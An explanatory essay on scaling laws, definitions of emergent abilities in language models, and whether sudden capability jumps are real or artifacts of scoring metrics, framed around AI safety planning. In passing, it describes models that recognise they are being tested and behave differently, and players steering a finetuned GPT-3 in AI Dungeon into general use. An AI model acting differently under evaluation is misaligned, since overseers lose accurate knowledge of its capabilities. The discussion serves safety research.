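# Do emergent capabilities call for a different approach to AI safety than extrapolating scaling laws?

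## What scaling laws predict, and the argument that this is not enough

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate an AI model's prediction error to its size and to the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these formulas to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. The formulas forecast how well the next model will predict text, but not which abilities will come with that improvement. Some researchers believe that important abilities, such as arithmetic or finding software flaws, appear at scales nobody foresaw. Such abilities are called "emergent".

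This matters for safety because much of safety practice also relies on forecasts. A company that expects its next model to be slightly more capable than the last will prepare slightly stronger safeguards and schedule its tests to match. If large changes in capability can occur without warning, planning this way may be a mistake. Whether it is depends on separate claims about how neural networks behave and how to act when prediction fails.

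### Training, loss and compute

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a corpus of about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens. During pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the model processes a very large corpus and, at each position, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The resulting model is called the base model.

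The procedure does not teach arithmetic or chemistry separately. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) explains why models can still acquire such abilities. Internet text records the outputs of human thinking, such as political argument and mathematical reasoning, so a model that predicts the text better also models those outputs better.

Post-training covers everything developers do to the base model after pretraining. They may finetune it on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Some of this is elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or finetuning to bring out what a model can already do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as the creation of an AI with "hard-to-predict emergent capabilities"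 and distinguishes it from the targeted elicitation that follows, though he acknowledges that newer methods can make the distinction less clear.

Developers score pretraining by the loss, where lower is better. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth and zero for certainty. The model's loss L is the average over text it did not see in training, measured in nats per token.

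Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99, OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5 on the company's internal code, gives a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.69. A loss of 0.76, its figure for a much later model, gives about 2.14. These numbers can be read as how many equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. They are comparable only if the test text and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, are the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists this as an obstacle to comparing companies and adds that the measure leaves out post-training altogether.

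Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimate about six operations per parameter per token, with two to produce the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

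Raw compute does not rank models reliably, because methods improve. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Researchers therefore also use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a loss that took the old method 3 × 10^24, the new model has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 on the old method's scale. An employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, prefers loss to raw compute as a yardstick because much of the recent speed-up in AI research appears to come from efficiency gains.

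### The scaling law

In its simplest form the law relates loss to compute:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

- L(C) is the loss that a model reaches after training with compute C.
- E is the irreducible loss. What comes earlier in a text does not settle what comes next, so even an ideal predictor would have a loss above zero.
- A is a positive constant that depends on the data, the tokenizer and the training method.
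- α is the exponent, which governs how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

The term A · C^(−α) is the reducible part of the loss. If α = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. If E were 1.7 and the present loss 2.7, a tenfold increase in compute would bring the loss down to about 2.59, and a second would bring it to about 2.49. Halving the reducible part would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million. Progress is slow, but the reducible part falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a developer can extend that line from small runs to a large one.

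According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy shortly after the main training run began, by fitting a law of this form to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Researchers took some years to settle on this formula. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of model size (exponent 0.076), of data (0.095) and of compute (0.050). Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They did not include E in their fit, so their exponents describe the whole loss, although they noted that the loss had to level off before reaching zero. They concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. Developers followed this advice and trained many of the next large models on about 300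 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a law with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third for finite training. Minimising the sum under a fixed budget C ≈ 6ND recovers the one-variable law, with α = pq/(p + q). Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

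Researchers still disagree somewhat about what went wrong in the first study. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the small size of most of its models and its use of the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the gap between the two studies' results to Kaplan and colleagues' decision not to count embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of the total in small models. When Pearce and Song left the same parameters out of the Chinchilla law at the same small sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73.

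The missing E also mattered. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the Hoffmann data, and their values of p and q give α ≈ 0.178 for the reducible part of the loss, which means ten times the compute cuts that part by about a third. Their estimate of E, the floor on the loss, is 1.817, compared with 1.693 in the original fit, so two fits to the same experiments differ by more than a tenth of a nat. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges that it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law, so there is no accepted theory to settle the difference.

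### From a lower loss to a new ability

A developer with a good scaling law can roughly predict the next model's loss. People care about downstream capability, meaning success at tasks such as arithmetic or finding software flaws, but the law has no term for it.

The loss is an average over every kind of text, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose the answers to arithmetic problems make up one token in ten thousand. A model that raises the probability it gives the right digit from 10% to 90% has acquired a usable skill, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0002. A forecast of the loss that was correct to three decimal places could miss this change.

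Other gains in ability do not show up in the loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has raised capabilities drastically, but Pachocki points out that it does not lower perplexity. He also expects that as loss nears its floor, whose value nobody knows, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger leaps in ability. To forecast a capability, researchers therefore have to find separately how performance on the task depends on loss or compute.

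### Two approaches to safety

A forecast-based approach sets safeguards and test dates by predicting the next model's capabilities from earlier models. Pachocki, for example, extrapolates from recent progress in his post and expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate such models, and that they have safety cases written and challenged by critics by the time anyone first uses the models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The deadline for all this work depends on the forecast, so the preparation will be late if the capabilities arrive earlier than predicted, for instance at a loss of 0.74.

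A forecast-independent approach provides protection that does not depend on predicting what the next model can do. Pachocki proposes such an approach too. Developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to current monitoring of a model's written chain of thought. The limit would hold back every ability beyond it, including those nobody has thought to test for.

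The two practices can coexist, as in Pachocki's proposal. The disagreement is over how far to rely on the first without the second.

### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on forecasts runs as follows.

1. Some capabilities of larger models cannot be forecast from smaller ones.
2. Dangerous capabilities or behaviours may be among them.
3. Safeguards timed by forecasts, even with testing, would then come too late.
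4. So safety needs an approach that does not rest on forecasts.

People often support the first step with testimony. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, goes further, saying that nobody on Earth predicted it. Both report that nobody forecast the capabilities, but the first step is the stronger claim that nobody could. A forecasting method could refute that claim by repeatedly making correct predictions about larger models, using only results from small models and naming the ability and score in advance. Some of the predictions would have to be about abilities at which the small models fail almost completely. They would also have to cover many abilities, because the claim concerns only some capabilities and one successful forecast would not refute it. The dispute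 over whether sudden jumps are real or produced by the choice of metric also bears on this step.

The second step requires only that some dangerous capabilities or behaviours (what a model tends to do) might not be forecastable. One such behaviour is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a situation is a test, which Pachocki expects to increase as the loss falls. The absence of dangerous surprises so far would not be enough to refute this step. A critic would need a reason to think that all the dangerous cases can be forecast. For instance, a serious cyberattack might require many component skills, each of which improves measurably in smaller models before the whole attack works.

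The third step concerns timing. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will lack some dangerous ability and so postpones the matching safeguard. If the model comes out of pretraining with the ability, testing is the remaining defence. The developer may have no test for that ability, or may fail to elicit it strongly enough to notice it, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Staff may already be using the model inside the company during this period. The step fails if frequent tests, during and after training, reliably catch unforeseen abilities early enough for the developer to add safeguards before harm occurs. Refuting it therefore requires measuring both how much warning the tests give and how long the safeguards take to build.

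The conclusion could fail even if the first three steps were true. Measures meant to work without forecasts might need them after all. A limit on training, for example, protects people only if the danger lies beyond it, so someone has to judge where to set it. The burdens of these measures might also outweigh the protection they give, in which case forecasts with generous safety margins could be the better policy. What a critic has to show depends on what "does not rest on" means. If it means that developers should add protections that still work when a forecast fails, the critic has to show that such protections are useless or too burdensome. If it means that developers should give up forecasting, the critic needs only to show that forecasts still improve decisions once the other protections are in place.

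## What "emergence" means: sudden, unforeseen, untrained or new in kind

Researchers call an ability "emergent" for any of four reasons: its score rose sharply as models grew, nobody forecast it, nobody trained the model for it, or the network developed a new internal organisation that merits its own description. An ability can have one of these properties and lack the rest. The case against relying on forecasts depends on unforeseen abilities, so evidence that an ability rose sharply, or arose without deliberate training, does not directly support that case.

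### From physics to language models

The idea reached AI through a physics essay, *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct how large collections of particles behave. One of his examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar pyramid twice as heavy, does so a tenth as often, and nobody had observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride doing it at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule made by a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never does it. Although size increases step by step along the series, a chemist has to describe the sugar differently, because its handedness is a lasting property.

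Anderson's examples of things that are new in kind differ in how hard they were to work out. He wrote that a crystal displays its new symmetry "suddenly and unpredictably", but noted that 19th-century scientists could deduce the regularity of crystals without complicated reasoning. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, was much harder. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed for 30 years before they explained it.

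Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, applied the idea to AI in a series of blog posts called *More Is Different for AI*. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and keeps "phase transition" for the sharp cases. In one of his slower examples, Warren Weaver proposed statistical machine translation in 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988, by which time storage was becoming cheap enough to hold millions of sentences of training text. In a faster one, GPT-3 could learn to translate from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had explicitly trained it to learn this way, and its score on a standard translation measure rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters.

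Steinhardt's main claim is that future systems will differ qualitatively from present ones, so people who only extrapolate trends should expect to be wrong often. He lists four transitions, dates them to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and infers that trends are breaking more and more frequently. This is thin evidence, because the list mixes changes in the whole field with changes in single models and, as he concedes in a footnote, probably suffers from selection bias and recency effects. The inference is also an extrapolation. The examples show that more scale can bring qualitative change, but not that a careful forecaster would have missed it. Steinhardt argues elsewhere in the series that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones.

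The best-known definition for language models comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which counts an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper adds that performance stays near random up to a critical scale and then climbs well above random, so simply extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the definition itself mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument relies on both. Read literally, the definition would also cover the basketball skills that professional players have but lacked at age five.

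An ability that is absent in smaller models may still be predictable. If every small model scores zero on a task, extrapolating from those scores will wrongly predict zero for a large model that has the ability. But another measurement on the same small models, such as the probability they give to the right answer, might have shown progress.

CSET distinguishes this usage from an older one in the study of complex systems, where a system shows emergence if it is hard to understand by looking at its parts. In the older sense, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because developers specify only the network's structure and the training procedure. The word has another meaning in "emergent misalignment", which is bad behaviour across many contexts that can follow when developers finetune a model on a narrow task.

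### Four properties and how to test for them

An ability is sharp if most of the improvement falls within a narrow range of scale. To test for this, a researcher has to choose the task, the score, the measure of scale and how narrow the range must be. For example, the rule might be that half the total improvement must fall within a twentyfold increase in training compute. Any cut-off is arbitrary, but fixing it beforehand stops people from calling every steep-looking graph a jump.

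Performance on one task can rise sharply while the loss falls smoothly, because the loss averages over much other text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares performance on a single task to daily weather, which is harder to predict than the seasonal average. How sharp the rise is also depends on the score the researcher plots, and a smoother score might make the jump disappear.

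An ability is unforeseen if people who had only earlier models to go on did not predict it. Forecasters can test this by writing down the ability, the score and a range before anyone trains the larger model. The result holds only for the methods and information they had at the time. McKenzie (2025), reviewing the concept across the sciences in *Emergence*, distinguishes logical prediction, deriving a property of the whole from knowledge of its parts alone, from historical prediction, predicting the property before its discovery. Theorists, for example, explained superconductivity only after experimenters had found it. An explanation that comes after a model arrives is too late for that model's safety planning, though it may help with the next one.

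Developers can also be surprised by a capability that nobody thought to ask about, and a written forecast cannot reveal this kind of surprise. Ganguli and colleagues note that some capabilities, even whole areas of competence, may stay unknown until somebody happens to supply the right input. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon had finetuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game. Developers can find such capabilities only by searching the finished model for abilities they had not planned to test for.

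An ability is untrained if the developer did not choose any data, objective or reward to produce it. Steinhardt describes emergent capabilities in this sense in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), calling them "not explicitly designed or intended". Training records can show whether the developer intended an ability, but not whether the data taught it anyway. Text collected from the web contains sums, translations and conversations even if the developer did not select it for them. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell suggest in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that training on so much language may have implicitly programmed models to do tasks such as arithmetic.

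Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve "emergence" for abilities that are new in kind, so a jump in accuracy is not enough. Their main example is fluid flow, which an engineer can predict from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. These quantities are coarse-grained, meaning each one summarises detail that the prediction does not need. Emergence in this sense does not have to be sudden. The equivalent in a language model would be a small set of internal variables that explain how it performs a task without reference to its individual weights. To test for this, researchers have to find such variables, check that they predict the model's outputs, and alter them to see whether its behaviour changes as expected.

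Few claims about language models have passed this test. The closest case that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is a model that other researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. The model appeared to have formed an internal picture of the board, but Krakauer and colleagues find only weak evidence that it uses this picture to choose its moves, and a later study described what it had learned as a large bag of heuristics. They also give an example of a jump in performance that they would not call emergence. A computer program missing its final control loop does nothing useful, but it works once a programmer adds the loop.

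The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, uses a weaker test. A network's ability to recognise cats is spread across its weights and belongs to no single neuron or layer, which he considers enough to make it an emergent property of the whole. By that standard, almost everything a network can do is emergent. This may be right as philosophy, but it cannot help anyone tell which abilities will surprise developers. The stricter test could help more with that, though it leaves most cases undecided for now.

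### Four cases

When water freezes, the change is sharp and new in kind, since ice has a regular structure and a rigidity that liquid water lacks. The change is also predictable, because people have watched water freeze many times and know its freezing point. Developers who train a model at a new scale have no such record. Boiling shows that a sharp change need not be new in kind. McKenzie points out that density jumps when a liquid boils, yet liquid and gas differ only in degree. An experimenter can turn one into the other without any jump by varying pressure and temperature together.

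A skill can also grow gradually while nobody measures it. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as recommendation systems, which suggest films or products to customers. The models got better at this as they grew, with very little task-specific data. This surprised the team, because researchers had not typically studied large generative models for this purpose. Once they measured the skill, they could relate it to scale, and they proposed using that kind of analysis to forecast a model's economic value.

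Three-digit addition is the standard example of a jump. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The largest model used about 13 times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter model, according to Wei and colleagues' figures. About nine-tenths of the rise therefore falls within a thirteenfold increase in compute, which is sharp under the twentyfold rule. There is no score between these two models, so we cannot tell whether accuracy rose steadily over that range or jumped somewhere inside it. Anyone extrapolating from the small models' scores would have missed the ability. It is less clear that addition is new in kind, because nobody has conclusively ruled out that the models rely on memorised examples or other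 shortcuts.

Fluent conversation looks like a jump mainly because of how people first encountered it. McKenzie recalls that ChatGPT's release surprised both the public and AI researchers, some of whom had thought such capabilities were a decade away, and he likens the moment to a phase transition. But that surprise doesn't show that conversation improved sharply with scale, because most users had never seen the weaker models that came before. Conversation also draws on many skills, including grammar, factual knowledge and keeping track of what the other person said. These probably improved gradually, though no agreed score exists that could confirm it. Conversation was also at least partly trained, since the base model learned from dialogue in its corpus and developers then used post-training to make it a better conversational partner.

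The table sets out the results.

| Case | Sharp | Unforeseen | Untrained | New in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing water | Yes | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| Gradual skill that nobody measured | No | Yes | Usually | Unknown |
| Three-digit addition | Yes, if only exact answers count | Yes, from small models' scores | Yes, though web text contains sums | Not shown |
| Fluent conversation | Probably not | Yes, by many | Only in part | Not shown |

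### Which properties matter for safety

Being unforeseen is the property that matters most, because safeguards take time to build and developers need warning. They would have two years to prepare for a sharp jump that forecasters correctly predicted two years ahead, but no warning of an ability that grew slowly over the same two years if nobody measured it. Testing alone can take a long time. CSET notes that researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks.

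Without a forecast, the sharper a capability's rise, the less warning tests can give. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold each year. A rise spread over a thirteenfold increase in compute, like the one in addition, would take nearly two years. A developer that trained and tested models at intermediate sizes would see much of that rise happen, while one that went straight from the smaller model to the larger would see only an abrupt jump.

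The other two properties have less direct effects. An untrained ability is more likely to escape notice because no one set out to produce it, but an ability trained on purpose can be just as harmful. A change in kind could make old tests misleading, because developers designed them for systems that worked differently. It could also help make models safer. Krakauer and colleagues observe that a compact description of a system provides ways to control it, and a model without one might be harder to make safe.

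A serious objection to this ranking is that people rarely foresee new technology in detail, and they cope because most changes are gradual. Weak versions of a harmful ability appear first, do limited damage and prompt a response. If abilities always grew slowly, developers could manage without forecasts, so on this view an unforeseen ability becomes dangerous when it also appears suddenly. Steinhardt gives this view some support in *More Is Different for AI*, where he warns that some failures may appear too quickly for developers to wait for them before acting.

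The objection is convincing for abilities that many people use openly, such as writing persuasive text, because users will come across the weak versions. It is much less convincing where a weak version does nothing visible. CSET points out that a model that can almost perform a task may be little more useful than one that cannot perform it at all. An attack on a computer network that needs ten steps achieves little if the model can manage only nine, so steady progress in skill can still end in a sudden change in what an attacker can do. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they oppose, to illustrate how harmful abilities can "emerge quietly" in areas where nobody is using the models yet. In such cases, slow growth gives developers time only if they are already measuring the relevant ability, which requires having foreseen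 that it might matter.

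## Are the jumps real or produced by the metric?

Claims that language models gain abilities suddenly rest on graphs of scores against scale. The shape of these graphs depends partly on how researchers score the answers, so a jump may not reflect a sudden change in the models. Three Stanford researchers have shown that the choice of score explains much of the best-known evidence, including GPT-3's arithmetic. It does not explain all of it, because on some tasks models stay at chance level even under smoother scores. The argument also offers only limited reassurance about safety, since many kinds of harm require completing a whole task.

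### The evidence for jumps

Wei and colleagues gathered published results on five families of models: GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. In their main examples, the prompt contained a few solved problems and the model then had to solve a new one without further training. Three of their cases show how widely the scale at which an ability appeared could vary:

- On a set of arithmetic problems (three-digit addition and subtraction, and two-digit multiplication), GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models did so until about 10^23 FLOP, at 68 billion.
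- On MMLU, the exam benchmark, models with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing. Models with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better.
- On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla were still guessing at around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24.

Word in Context also shows how a failure can mislead people. When GPT-3 failed the task, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause and proposed trying a different design. PaLM later succeeded without that redesign, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

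Some prompting and finetuning techniques also helped only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP. Finetuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved models of around 100 billion. A developer who had tried either technique on small models would probably have given up on it. But these thresholds can move. Another team soon got similar instruction-following from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

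The graphs do not show how abrupt the changes were, because developers had trained few large models and the points lie far apart. The largest Gopher model used about 43 times as much compute as the second-largest, and the largest Chinchilla model used about 66 times as much as the second-largest. These gaps are too wide to tell whether half the improvement on MMLU fell within a twentyfold increase in compute.

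An ability does not always need the same amount of training compute to appear. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in the BIG-Bench collection, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which had used more compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may be the reason.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also examines whether the scores themselves produced the jumps. It reports both the usual score and the loss on the correct answer for six BIG-Bench tasks. For LaMDA models of up to about 27 billion parameters, the loss improved while the usual score stayed near chance. But the jumps remained when three tasks were rescored with partial credit, so the paper concludes that all-or-nothing scoring is at best an incomplete explanation.

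### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a mathematical model with testable predictions. Suppose a model's loss on each token of the correct answer is ℓ. Since the loss is −ln p, the probability of getting that token right is

p = e^(−ℓ)

Now suppose the answer has k tokens and the marker gives credit only if all of them are right. If the tokens are independent, the probability of full marks is

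exact match = p^k = e^(−kℓ)

The table shows this for a five-token answer, assuming ℓ starts at 2 and halves with every tenfold increase in model size. The numbers are invented, but scaling laws describe this kind of smooth fall in loss.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Each token right | All five right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
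| 100 | 0.50 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

Every column describes the same models, but the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, while exact match barely rises over the first tenfold increase in size and then climbs steeply. This happens because the slope of p^k is k · p^(k−1), which is tiny when p is small. With five tokens, raising p by one percentage point adds less than 0.01 points to exact match when p is 20%, but about 3.3 points when p is 90%.

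A short test exaggerates the effect, because researchers would report that the first two models in the table both lack the ability. The second model has a true success rate of 0.7%, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about half the time. The first would get about one question in 22,000 right on average.

Multiple-choice scoring can also hide progress. A model usually scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, its probability for the correct one can rise from 30% to 49% without changing the score, while a further rise to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. If models start to favor the correct option on many questions at about the same scale, the average score jumps.

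The same reasoning applies to three-digit addition, where GPT-3's accuracy rose from under 1% to 8% and then 80%. If the three digits of each answer are independent, the success rate per digit went from under 22% to 43% and then 93%. Random guessing would get 10% of digits right, so the small models may have been making progress that barely affected the share of fully correct answers. But going from 43% to 93% is still a big gain for a thirteenfold increase in compute, and to predict the jump, a forecaster would have had to know that the success rate per digit was about to rise that fast.

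The calculation is rough because it assumes that tokens are independent, which they are not. A missed carry, for example, can make more than one digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this but find that the formula still gives curves like the published ones.

### Three tests of the explanation

The Stanford team first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they marked each whole answer right or wrong, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. When they re-marked the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, the models improved steadily with size. The team also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got whole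 answers right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

This is good evidence that the small models had some of the skill. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth throughout, because the two largest models differ 26-fold in size and the team had no models of intermediate size.

Their second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. If the metric produces the jumps, they should cluster under a few metrics rather than appear under any reasonable one. The team found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Over 92% of the jumps in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That percentage would be weaker evidence if those two metrics also covered most of the tasks, so the team also re-scored tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice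 grade. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

They also warned that some apparent jumps might be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper's own total is about a million), so a few would probably look like jumps by chance.

For the third test, the team deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the share of photographs reconstructed with an error below a fixed cut-off, the score jumped suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. The experiments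 show that the choice of score alone can produce a jump, but not that every jump in a language model arose this way.

The team also pointed out that two of the partial-credit scores Wei and colleagues had tried, BLEU and ROUGE, can change sharply themselves. Both compare the wording of an answer with reference answers. BLEU, for example, multiplies together measures of how many one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences match, so a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token made both scores fall steeply. This also weakens Steinhardt's example of GPT-3's translation score rising from 5 to 25, because that score was BLEU. The team's argument does not explain Wei and colleagues' finding that, on three tasks where models had to write out an answer, the loss itself began to fall faster at about the scale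 where accuracy began to rise sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and people have often taken their result to mean that emergence is an illusion. Schaeffer encouraged this reading in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful. It states that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in it should be taken to mean that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

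### Tasks where smoother scores do not help

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks where smoother scores did not reveal progress, which suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation for the jumps. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of data. All the models used the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text, so their losses were comparable.

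Du and colleagues then plotted performance on 12 benchmarks against loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, such as general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, performance improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school maths problems in English and in Chinese. On these, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

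To check whether the scoring method produced the jumps, the team re-scored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. Neither measure showed real progress before the threshold. A shortage of questions is unlikely to explain the MMLU result, because the test has 14,042 questions, enough to measure a 25% success rate to within about 0.7 percentage points.

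The Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. For a question with four options, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), and lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on option A is right a quarter of the time and averages 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, even though neither model's prediction depends on the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress.

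Du and colleagues think the same problem affects the Stanford team's LaMDA result. They infer from the published values that the team divided each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better on the four tasks than it would have by giving every option equal probability, and the smooth improvement in the smaller models would come from their guesses becoming less extreme. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks, where the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together as models grew and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose.

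A quantity can improve smoothly and still be a poor measure of a skill. In a multiple-choice test, the skill is telling right options from wrong ones, so the probability of the right option means little unless a researcher compares it with the probabilities of the wrong ones.

Du and colleagues have not shown that these abilities arrive all at once. Performance climbed gradually beyond the threshold, so their graphs bend rather than jump. They tried smoother scores on only two of the four tasks, and another measure might have shown earlier progress on those two. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their text and tokenizer.

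If thresholds of this kind exist, scaling laws could help with forecasting after all. Suppose loss falls with the number of parameters N as L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant, and an ability needs a loss below some threshold η. The smallest model with the ability then has

N = N₀ · (η − E)^(−1/α)

parameters. A developer who knew η could work out roughly how big a model would have to be. But Du and colleagues found their threshold by training models that crossed it. For an ability that no model has yet, η is unknown, and they see no guarantee that there are further thresholds at larger scales.

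### Do the jumps "evaporate"?

According to the Stanford paper, claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different metric or with better statistics. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reject this in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They object first that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when asked to add 4237 and 5487, it gets nearly full credit because only one digit is wrong, but the correct answer is 9724, so it is off by 7,000.

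Critics are right that a low edit distance doesn't make a model useful for bookkeeping. But the Stanford team's argument requires only a quantity that improves before the model gets whole answers right, and the number of correct digits does so.

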